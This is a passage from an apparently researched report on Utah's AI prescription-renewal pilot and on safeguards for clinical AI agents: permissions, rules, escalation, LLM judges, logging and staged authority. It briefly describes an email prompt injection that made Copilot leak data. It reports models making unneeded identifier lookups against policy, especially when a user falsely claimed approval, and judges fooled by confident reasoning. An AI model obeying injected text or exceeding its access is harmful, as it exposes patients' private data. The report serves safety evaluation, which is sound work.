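Under the stricter rule, physicians would have to review 250 completed renewals in each of nine groups before the trial could leave its first stage. At the pace of the first nine months, when 600 renewals were completed, that would take almost three years even if patients were spread evenly across the groups. The agreement can last two years at most. If escalated and abandoned requests also count, the total of 2,317 requests just exceeds the 2,250 needed, but it would be enough only if the requests were spread almost evenly across the groups. The state could also lower the threshold, because the director of the AI office can amend the protocol in writing after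 consulting the state's licensing division.

### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Much of the dispute is about what data the system can access. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues note that public materials do not show that it can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. Their main objection, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, is that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a rule to escalate when a patient's kidneys are failing does nothing if the only evidence is a blood test in a hospital's record and the patient doesn't know the result.

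In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, whereas a full health record can also show test results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and a doctor's decision to stop a drug. The dispensing data may not show that a doctor has stopped a drug, so the old prescription can still look valid.

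The officials argued that ordinary renewals often rest on no more information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills of non-controlled drugs without the prescriber's authorization. The officials conceded that these comparisons are imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. They also accepted that missing information generally matters most in chronic disease care, which is what Doctronic handles. An emergency refill is also meant to last only until the patient reaches a prescriber, whereas Doctronic's service replaces that contact.

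The memorandum sets out three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a drug only if it can retrieve the patient's health record, or if the patient accepts a free video appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these on the first or second visit, but may renew the drug anyway if the patient declines and gives a reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The officials recommended B, arguing that A would shut out some of the people the service could help most, such as the 22% of Utah adults without a primary care provider. They overstated what these patients would lose under A, because a patient with no retrievable record could still take the free appointment. Patients without a regular doctor may also have nobody else checking their blood tests, so an unexamined renewal is riskiest for them. However, B would show why patients decline, which nobody knows yet.

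### Whether the list excludes drugs that need blood tests

The drug list includes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, although the memorandum says it excludes them. The case for Option B rests partly on this mistaken claim. The memorandum reasons that, with those drugs excluded, the full record would add only modest protection for the drugs on the list.

| Drug on the list | Relevant test | Where the test comes up |
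|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid | Thyroid function | Nonalgorithmic; the memorandum also lists thyroid tests among the benefits of a full record |
| Sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure | Blood tests for safe use | Nonalgorithmic |
| Metformin, for diabetes | Kidney function | The memorandum's account of what a full record adds |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Basic metabolic panel, which includes salts and kidney function | The memorandum's proposed new conditions |
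| Apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners | Kidney function | The memorandum's proposed new conditions |

Levothyroxine and metformin are clearer examples than statins, since regular blood tests are a normal part of treatment with the first two. The memorandum also links statins to liver tests, but doctors no longer routinely repeat those in patients who feel well. Under Doctronic's protocol, the system asks whether patients have completed the appropriate tests, and TechTarget reports that the AI escalated some cases because they needed new laboratory work. The system seems to depend largely on patients to report their tests.

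A narrower claim, that the list excludes many of the drugs that most need blood tests, would be true. The list leaves out warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, whose safe use depends on close monitoring. But plenty of the drugs still on the list need blood tests too, which weakens the state's argument that a full record would add little safety.

The memorandum also proposes changes for particular drugs, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones, from the list of drugs the system can renew. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bruising, bleeding, signs of a stroke caused by bleeding, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any of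 these questions, the case would go to a physician. The first refill would last only 30 days, a physician would see the patient at about three months and then twice a year, and current laboratory results would have to be on file.

The AI could not renew short courses of prednisone and similar steroids by itself, and long-term users of these drugs would need regular visits. Patients taking chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at three months.

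These conditions are sensible but cover the list unevenly. Ticagrelor, another antiplatelet drug that can cause bleeding, is on the list but has no screening questions. The rule for chlorthalidone does not extend to furosemide or spironolactone, which also affect the body's salts. Fierce Healthcare later reported 191 eligible drugs, which would fit the removal of flecainide, though it did not say which drug had been removed.

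As part of the state's vetting, several clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and persuaded the state to remove some drugs, but flecainide stayed on it until board members objected in public.

### The medical board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending an immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said at a March meeting that he feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths". Members also heard that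 doctors could not opt their patients out of the program, because the choice belonged to the patient.

State officials refused the next day. They wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician reviewed every refill, so the program was already operating safely at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the trial at any time. KUER noted that the letter did not give those professionals' overall conclusions. According to Perrone, the five members of the program's oversight board were AI specialists, and none were doctors.

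The officials' main point was true, but it answered only part of the objection. The board was worried about an AI renewing prescriptions without a physician's decision, and the state defended a stage in which a physician still decides. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose the move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

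The state's stronger argument is about patients who go without their medicine. The May memorandum cites estimates that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. It adds that new patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI can renew an eligible drug in minutes.

But the figure of 125,000 deaths covers people who miss medicine for any reason. Some stop taking it because of side effects, cost or doubt that it is helping, and faster renewal solves none of these problems. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, and his examples included being unable to afford the drug. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen, in a New England Journal of Medicine commentary excerpted in gutsandgrowth's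 *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, ask whether the trial addresses a clinically meaningful problem.

The trial could help answer that question, but it had not done so by the spring. About three months in, the AI office said it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. It had heard praise for the service's round-the-clock hours and multiple languages. Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts", which shows that patients find the service convenient but not that they would otherwise have missed doses. To find that out, the state would need to compare users with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

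Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, told KUER that flaws in the data collection could leave the state with poor data as well as harmed patients, and he wanted the state to suspend the program and redesign it. Michelle Mello of Stanford was less critical in a JAMA Health Forum commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), where she saw meaningful safeguards and a possible model for better access. According to Stanford FSI's summary of the commentary, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she also noted that there was little information on performance and no plan for an independent evaluation, and that patients who skip the visit lose a chance to get preventive care.

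### Who answers for a bad renewal

The state's waiver protects Doctronic from some regulators but not from lawsuits. If the company follows the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not act against it for renewing prescriptions without a license. The division also won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In the third stage, most prescriptions could therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the case. Under the agreement, injured patients can still sue, but the company is exempt from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give patients access to it, which could make a claim harder to prove.

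However, when state officials reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 for any patient with 50 or fewer renewals in six months. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues found that the terms also required individual arbitration of disputes.

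The officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the trial. They reasoned that a company that helps issue prescriptions exercises the kind of judgment for which doctors can be sued. It is unknown whether a court would have enforced the original terms. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have had little chance to consider malpractice claims involving AI.

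### The later pilots

By April, Utah had approved a second company, Legion Health, to test AI renewals of some psychiatric drugs. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported further pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Nolla and August AI among the companies with pilots and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The outside evaluators may answer part of Mello's criticism, depending on how much patient data they can see.

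According to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), the AI in the acne pilot can issue a patient's first prescription, which Doctronic's system may not do, but doctors must review every case. Choosing a new drug requires a diagnosis and gives the system more ways to go wrong than renewing an existing prescription. In the third stage of Doctronic's pilot, the AI would make a simpler decision with less supervision, so neither pilot is clearly riskier.

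Mello considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk, but warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use soon leads to approval of much broader ones. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. If it adds them after physicians have stopped reviewing renewals in advance, the agreement rates from the first stage will provide little evidence of how well the system handles them, because that sample included no injectables.

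## Technical limits and automatic checks on an agent's actions

When no clinician signs an agent's orders, software has to stop the errors that a clinician might have caught. An order can pass through several safeguards before it reaches the patient. Most of them raise d, the share of harmful errors caught before they take effect, or r, the share that someone reverses in time. They also block some correct orders, delay others or take up staff time.

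### Permissions limited to the task

Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have access only to what its task requires. A refill agent needs to read medicines, blood pressures and kidney tests and to create renewals, but not to read psychotherapy notes or order chemotherapy. Hospitals can set such limits with SMART on FHIR, an authorization framework for record systems. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, the framework can restrict an agent to certain types of entry, for particular patients, during a particular session. The server refuses any other request, whatever the model writes.

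Narrow permissions mainly lower s, the average severity of an error, because they rule out the most dangerous actions. They also prevent some errors entirely, since an agent restricted to one patient's record cannot write to another's. However, someone has to decide what each task needs, and an agent that meets an unforeseen need has to stop.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the task calls for it. Vendors of clinical tools often ask for broad access because it simplifies installation.

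Misleading text is another reason for narrow permissions. Agents read patients' messages, scanned letters and web pages, and a language model does not reliably separate information from instructions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, since fixed, that let a specially written email make the assistant expose private data without the user doing anything. Text can also mislead an agent by accident. For example, an agent might take "increase the dose" in an old discharge letter as a current instruction. Narrow permissions don't prevent such mistakes, but they limit what a misled agent can do.

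Telling an agent not to access data is a weaker safeguard than removing its access. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models clinical tasks on synthetic records, along with a tool that returned names, addresses and other identifiers. Most of the tasks did not require the identifiers. On those tasks, three models still used the tool in 1.3% to 6.7% of runs under the strictest written policy. Claude Opus 4.8 never did, and GPT-5.5 did so only when its instructions set no limit on access. The other three models were especially likely to use the tool when a user claimed, without evidence, that access was already approved.

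Lee and colleagues also tested a gate, which checks before each tool call whether the task needs the identifiers. They applied it to calls proposed by the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the gate, none of the 1,356 unnecessary calls got through, and the gate wrongly blocked 0.6% of the 3,832 necessary ones. When DeepSeek checked its own calls, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Both gates were given the criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks, so they would probably make more mistakes on less clear-cut work. If a hospital knows in advance that a task doesn't need the identifiers, it can withhold the tool instead.

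Permissions limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but they don't ensure that a particular action is right. An agent allowed to renew lisinopril can still renew it wrongly, for example when the patient is dizzy.

### Fixed rules before an order goes out

Fixed rules, which are checks in ordinary code that an order must pass, raise d. One rule might reject a magnesium order unless the record contains a result from the last 24 hours. Another might compare the record number in the order with the one in the doctor's request. Code can easily catch single-digit changes in record numbers, which language models have missed.

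*Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources and explains why limits on an agent's actions belong in code. The aid's software screens out questions about drug doses before they reach the model, so refusing them does not depend on the model following an instruction. Developers can test the rule, and it stays the same when they replace the model.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a safety policy fixed rules could enforce for the record agent in MedAgentBench. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they had language models draft one with 88 requirements, 57 of which were within the agent's control. Fixed rules could enforce 34 of the 57. Of these, 29 needed only simple checks, and the other five required tracking the order of steps or the flow of information. Rules could not enforce requirements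 such as keeping a neutral tone or never inventing facts. The enforceable share could be quite different for a real hospital's policy, because language models wrote this one.

In tests on three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues found that rules did not reduce the number of tasks agents completed, and sometimes increased it. They suggest this is because a blocked agent gets a clear message and can try again. But rules can be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to turn the same 88 requirements into enforceable rules, including an allergy check before any drug order. When they replayed recorded benchmark runs, the rules blocked all 89 runs that used the benchmark's original tools and tried to write to the record.

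The high block rate is weak evidence of how many dangerous orders the rules would stop, or how many good ones they would let through. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, but the benchmark gives the agent nobody to ask. The allergy rule fired only three times across all the replayed runs. Mondl and colleagues, who work for the company Sondera, warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often.

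The scope of a rule also matters. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that had a drug-safety check for writing tasks such as patient leaflets. When the developers extended the check to every kind of task, the system's benchmark score fell by 13.8 points in a 50-case test, so they narrowed the check again.

Critics of Utah's trial pointed out that a rule can also fail because it never receives the relevant information. A rule that blocks lisinopril renewals after a low blood-pressure reading would still allow the dizzy patient's renewal. The hospital could require a reading from the past month, but that would also stop many safe renewals. Blank fields are also ambiguous. An empty allergy list may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, so a rule that assumes there are no allergies will sometimes be wrong.

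*Dampening and Amplifying Clinical Uncertainty* (Yogev, Parag and colleagues, 2026) studies a hospital unit in Israel that treats children with cancer. The unit's software uses no AI and applies 110 fixed rules to data from seven information systems. In its first 62 working days, it intercepted 61 safety events, such as a mistyped weight that would have distorted a chemotherapy dose. All 61 came from information that was missing, wrong, late or in the wrong place, and none from a gap in clinical knowledge. The software looks for such problems, so these results are weak evidence about the unit's other errors. They do show how much more useful a rule can be when it draws on several systems at once.

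Rules that search free text are particularly fragile. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built word-matching rules that detected all 30 of their test phrases but none of the 30 paraphrases. The rules detected "shortness of breath" but missed "dyspnea", the medical term for it. A rule meant to find a numb arm also matched "pharmacy, lot number", because "pharmacy" contains "arm" and "number" contains "numb".

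### Escalation when a case is doubtful

An agent can raise d by escalating the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 400 synthetic episodes, including refill requests and calls to a nurse. In some versions, a fact was missing, two sources conflicted, or a danger sign arrived late. The best of five small open-weight models chose an acceptable action in 97% of the straightforward versions. But the models missed 32% to 97% of the cases that needed escalation, even when they were told to look for danger signs and to treat missed escalations as the worse error.

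Models often identified the danger but responded too weakly. In one episode, a model was asked to replace a patient's potassium because a morning result was low. A newer result was high, though the blood sample may have been damaged. The model identified the risk but declined the task instead of alerting anyone, and reported 95% confidence.

In this study, the models' average stated confidence was 83% to 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. Escalating cases to a human only when confidence fell below a threshold brought no improvement. Adding rules that checked for conflicts, missing facts and danger signs cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but also escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that did not need it. A single author decided which cases needed escalation, and no clinician checked those decisions. The largest model tested had 9.7 billion parameters, so the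 best current agents may well do better.

An agent may have to hand over most cases to be more accurate on those it keeps. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a system kept only 33% of patients in one group, and its first choice of drug was correct for 94% of them. In another group, it kept 40% and was correct for 96% of them.

In the earlier example of 10,000 refills with 200 harmful errors, suppose the agent escalates 85% of the errors and 10% of the correct renewals. Clinicians would receive 1,150 cases. About one in seven (170) would contain an error, and the patients in the other 980 cases would wait without benefit.

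Too many escalations also make people worse at handling them. Yogev and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians judged up to 95% of alerts in some deployed systems to be inconsequential. At that rate, a nurse who dismisses an alert unread is correct 19 times out of 20, and reading every alert takes time away from patients. Nurses therefore gradually learn to dismiss alerts, including some that matter, so adding a new alert can lower the share of errors that staff catch through existing ones. The Israeli unit tried to avoid this by triggering alerts only when somebody had to act and by adjusting thresholds that proved too sensitive. It kept no record of how often staff overrode the alerts, so nobody knows how well this worked.

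### Holding an order before release

A hospital can hold an agent's orders in a queue for a set time before they go to the pharmacy. The delay raises d by giving other checks time to work, and an order is easy to cancel before anyone has acted on it. Software can also check the held orders as a group. Thirty magnesium orders in an hour, on a ward that usually has three, suggest a fault even if each order looks reasonable. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends an automatic pause for such patterns. It also advises hospitals to test both the pause and the manual process that takes over before they need them.

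Holding an order delays treatment. An hour hardly matters for a lisinopril refill but could matter a great deal for a patient whose heart rhythm is unstable. New blood test results may also arrive while the order is held, so the software should repeat its checks just before release. The delay helps only if a person or program examines the queue.

Sending the order can also go wrong. If an agent orders magnesium and gets no reply, sending the order again could double the dose if the first one went through, but the patient gets nothing if it didn't and the agent doesn't retry. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added faults of this kind to MedAgentBench tasks and tested MedGuard, a layer of code between the agent and the record. MedGuard checks that the data an agent receives belong to the right patient. When an order gets no reply, it compares the record from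 before and after the order was sent to see whether the order arrived.

In 60 trials where the order had arrived but the reply was lost, one model created 51 duplicate orders when it simply retried and none with MedGuard. Across nine setups of small open-weight models, MedGuard raised the success rate under faults by 14 to 47 percentage points on tasks that the model could complete without faults.

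Safety did not always improve along with success. In 202 faulty runs that required an action, unsafe changes to the record fell from 67 to 5 for one model but rose from 22 to 71 for another. MedGuard also failed in all 60 trials for each of four models when a new order took time to appear in the record. In a further test, it replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, and one model could no longer correct its requests. That model's unsafe changes fell from 12 to zero, which a hospital tracking only unsafe changes would have counted as a success, but the model completed 297 of 732 tasks, down from 481.

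### Independent checks and the fault-injection study

A second model can act as a judge that reads what the agent did and flags unsafe actions. This raises d if it happens before the order is released, but can only raise r if it happens afterward. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how well judges do this by planting errors in correct work.

Two open-weight agents attempted 315 tasks, mostly from MedAgentBench, twice each. Ghafouri kept runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Adding scripted runs where suitable ones were lacking brought the total to 193 correct runs. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error of one of eight types. Six open-weight judges assessed the correct and faulty runs separately, without knowing which was which.

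The main score is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged, because a judge could catch every fault by flagging every run. The table gives this score in percentage points for judges instructed to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Faults that left the final answer unchanged | Faults that changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
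| Also the agent's requests and orders | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect faults that left it unchanged. They also flagged 56% of the correct runs when the instructions asked for a single overall verdict. Judges improved most when they saw the record's actual responses, which they could compare with the agent's claims. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the score for misreported test values by 18 points, perhaps because a confident explanation made a wrong value more convincing.

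The next table compares three ways of finding the faults. The judges' column shows how often a majority of the six judges flagged a faulty run.

| Fault | Runs | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
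| Action contradicts the test result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Agent misreports a value from the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, because it checks only the order, and the order was correct. On a ward, such an agent would be right only by luck, and the same order could be wrong for the next patient if their magnesium were normal. The problem also occurred without any planted fault. In nine of the 587 ordinary runs that the grader accepted, the checker found that the agent had correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the result that justified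 the decision.

The grader needs reference answers, which no hospital has for its own patients. The checker and the judges don't, and together they caught 97% of the planted faults because they miss different ones. The judges caught every wrong code, for which the checker had no rule, but missed most of the misreported values. In nine of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation mentioned that a value contradicted the record, yet the run was still rated safe.

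Adding more judges helped much less. All six together scored 85 points, compared with 81 for the best single judge. The gain was small because the judges tended to miss the same faults. Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. In 10,000 orders with 100 faults, a judge that caught 85 of them would also raise about 255 false alarms, and staff might soon stop reading its warnings carefully. If 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of the warnings would be correct. The share of warnings that are false therefore rises as agents make fewer errors.

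The 97% is probably higher than a hospital would see. Ghafouri planted one fault per run in short tasks on a single simulated record, and real errors may be subtler or come in combinations. Ghafouri also both defined the faults and wrote the checker's rules. Correct runs were included only if they passed the checker, so the study cannot show how often it would block good work. Fixed rules, not clinicians, assigned each fault's severity, and only 12 of the 416 faults were in the highest category. The largest judge had about 120 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better, but they would still have trouble with a test result that neither they nor the agent had seen.

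### Logging

A log can raise r by helping people find an error sooner, though it does not stop the error. It can also lower p, the chance of a harmful error in later decisions, if developers use it to correct the cause. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends recording which agent opened which entry for which patient, when, and what it then did. Lee and colleagues would also record the task and the purpose of each access. The final answer cannot replace a log because it may not show what the agent accessed. In their results, under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of the unneeded calls for identifiers left no trace of those identifiers in the answer.

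Logs take up storage and staff time, and they can add to the private information that the hospital has to protect. Qi and colleagues recommend making them tamper-evident, so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. The most common failure is probably that nobody reads them. Software can help by detecting unusual patterns of actions or a sudden change in how often clinicians override the agent. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic suggest monitoring both signals, among others.

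### Reversal

Reversal raises r only if someone discovers the error in time to act. *Why digital health fails silently* describes mix-ups of patient details that go unnoticed through several stages of care until treatment is late, duplicated or sent to the wrong place. By then, staff may have little time to recover. For this reason, *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* would accept review after the fact only if the actions are easy to reverse and too numerous to approve individually, and there is a reliable way to spot unusual ones.

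Letting an agent reverse its own actions conflicts with least privilege. An agent that may cancel orders can undo its mistakes, but it can also cancel a drug that the patient needs. A hospital could let the agent create orders and leave cancellation to staff or to a separate program with its own checks. That program needs the log to find everything the agent wrote, and staff need it to find out who has since read or copied a wrong entry. The hospital could rehearse the correction before launch by placing a wrong order for a fictitious patient and timing how long staff take to find it, cancel it and correct every copy.

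## Granting authority in stages: evidence, rules and liability

Before a hospital lets an agent act without a signature, it has to decide what evidence is enough and who can withdraw the permission. In their viewpoint on delegated clinical action, Liu and Liu propose making that decision separately for each action. An excellent record of booking appointments would not count as evidence for letting an agent renew prescriptions. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not define how human oversight should change as a system becomes more autonomous, and Liu and Liu's procedure would fill that gap.

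### Two documents for one drug

Liu and Liu's proposal rests on two documents. The first, the automation scope of practice, records what a system may do and under what conditions. It is named after the rules that set out what a nurse or pharmacist may do. Here is an invented example for an agent that renews only lisinopril.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew lisinopril at the current dose for 30 days |
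| Not permitted | Start or stop a drug, change a dose, cancel an order |
| Patients | Adults who are not pregnant and have taken the same dose for six months |
| Required information | Blood pressure from the past three months, kidney and potassium tests from the past year, answers about new symptoms |
| Escalate when | The patient reports dizziness, fainting or a swollen face, or any information is missing or contradictory |
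| Authorization | A clinician signs each renewal until the hospital accepts the safety case |
| Responsible people | A named physician, and a pharmacist who can switch the agent off at any hour |
| Version | The exact model, instructions and software that the hospital tested |

The information an agent must check matters as much as the actions it may take. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that hospitals must now govern the steps an agent takes as well as its answer. An agent that renews lisinopril without checking the patient's kidney test result has broken the rules, even if the result is normal.

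The conditions also let a hospital start with the easiest patients, similar to the split that Jia and colleagues propose. Once there is evidence about patients with older blood-pressure readings, this agent could accept them too.

People may disagree about whether an agent should renew prescriptions by itself at all. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, which also uses the automation scope of practice, lists treatment selection among the tasks physicians must not delegate, and follow-up scheduling and monitoring reminders among those a system may carry out under preset rules. Its examples don't include renewals. A doctor who sees every refill as a fresh clinical judgment would put renewals among the tasks not to delegate, while one who sees a refill as continuing an earlier decision might let a system handle them under preset rules.

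The second document, the autonomy safety case, links the agent's authority to evidence from the hospital itself and lists the remaining risks. Suppose the hospital wants to show that letting the agent renew lisinopril without review does no more harm than the hospital's current process. It could break that claim into four parts.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognizes new symptoms however patients describe them | Simulated patients, then real messages | A patient who doesn't mention the symptom |
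| It uses the right patient's latest results | Tests with mixed-up records, and code that compares record numbers | Results held by another hospital |
| It renews only when a careful clinician would | Blinded comparison with clinicians | Mistakes that both make |
| Staff can find and reverse a bad renewal within two days | Drills with a fictitious patient | Tablets the patient has already taken |

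Setting out the argument this way makes it easier to challenge. A pharmacist can ask why two days is soon enough, or point out that the drills took place on a weekday. The argument could still be wrong, and a hospital that has already bought the agent has a reason to find its own evidence convincing. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their worked examples show how to classify actions but don't show that delegating them is safe. They want independent evaluators to test whether the method is feasible, how much work it takes and how it affects care.

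### Taking authority away

Liu and Liu propose that hospitals withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that supported it fail. A hospital might withhold authority from the refill agent if nobody has tested it on patients who write in Spanish. It might downgrade the agent to drafting when the vendor changes the model or the laboratory feed goes down. Renewals sent for the wrong patient would justify suspending the agent at once.

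Competence alone may not justify giving a system authority. In their companion viewpoint on physical devices, Liu and Liu consider a machine that repositions patients. If staff could not recover from a credible failure, the hospital would have to restrict the machine, redesign it or refuse to allow its use.

Some triggers need a numerical threshold, which is hard to choose because a low one causes false alarms and a high one delays detection. Suppose staff audit 100 renewals a month and the hospital accepts an error rate of 1%. If three errors in a month trigger a downgrade, a system with a true error rate of 1% will be downgraded by chance about once a year. Raising the threshold to four reduces these false alarms to about one every four or five years. But if the true error rate then triples to 3%, the audit has only a 35% chance each month of finding four or more errors, so the problem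 would typically last about three months before triggering a downgrade. A larger audit would detect it sooner.

A downgrade also requires people to review the agent's drafts. If the clinic has reassigned the staff who used to check refills, returning the agent to drafting creates a queue that nobody has time to clear, so managers will be reluctant to order the downgrade.

### Testing on simulated patients

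Simulated patients are a sensible first test because nobody gets hurt and the tester can choose the difficult cases. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic way to choose these cases for systems that take a patient's history. Most of the team worked at Ufonia, which makes such systems.

They began by listing 17 kinds of patient input, such as chitchat or disagreement with the system's summary, and 28 behaviors expected in response. They then used a set of keywords to work out how each behavior could fail, which produced 40 hazardous scenarios. A refill agent, for example, might be expected to ask about new symptoms. It could fail to ask, ask only after approving the renewal, or misread the answer, and each of these failures becomes a test.

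One language model plays the patient and another judges whether the conversation was safe. To check such judges, Lim and colleagues used 240 artificial conversations, 160 of which contained hazards inserted by a language model. Ten clinicians each assessed 24 of the conversations. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected 99.9% of the hazardous conversations, compared with 95% for the clinicians. Gemini and the clinicians each wrongly flagged 16% of the safe conversations.

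Two-thirds of those conversations were hazardous, far more than a hospital would expect from a decent system. If only 100 of 10,000 conversations were hazardous, the same judge would flag nearly all 100, along with about 1,600 safe ones. Clinicians taking five minutes per conversation would need more than 130 hours to check the false alarms. That is feasible once before a launch, but probably not every week. The inserted hazards may also have been easier to spot than natural ones.

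The simulated patients need checking too. A human factors researcher compared 28 conversations for realism and ranked Llama 3.3 70B highest among the models that had followed their scripts. This comparison is enough to choose a simulator, but it doesn't show that the simulator behaves like the clinic's own patients.

An average score can hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to test a decision aid that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. They built the patients' medical histories from real health records and varied whether the patients were cooperative, distracted or adversarial, and how well they understood medical language. One patient might mention "my morning pill for my nerves" where another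 would name the drug, its dose and the diagnosis.

Across 500 simulated conversations, the decision aid's first choice of medical concept was correct 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited literacy. Its drug recommendations also became less accurate as literacy fell. The simulator expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurately, so the loss of accuracy came mostly from how the decision aid handled plain or vague language. Human raters agreed only moderately about which literacy level a conversation represented, and real patients with limited literacy may write differently from simulated ones. Still, the 34-point gap is large enough that a hospital should check its own agent for the same pattern before giving it any authority.

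In the Oxford-led trial of symptom advice, simulated users did better than real people. An agent that passes tests with simulated patients may therefore still fail in a clinic, though one that fails them is unlikely to be ready. Tests of conversation also don't show whether the agent will send the right order afterwards.

### From silent running to sampled audit

The next step is silent running, in which the agent receives real requests and records what it would do, but nobody acts on its decisions. Clinicians handle the requests as usual, and the hospital then compares their decisions with the agent's. This tests the agent on the clinic's own messages, badly filled-in records and missing results without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

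A disagreement between the agent and the clinician doesn't show which was wrong, so a second clinician has to judge the disputed cases without knowing which decision was the agent's. The second clinician should also judge some cases where the two agreed, since both may have missed the same thing. Silent running can't test what happens when the agent asks a question, because the patient never receives it. If the agent's safety depends on asking about dizziness, for example, only simulation or live use can test that exchange.

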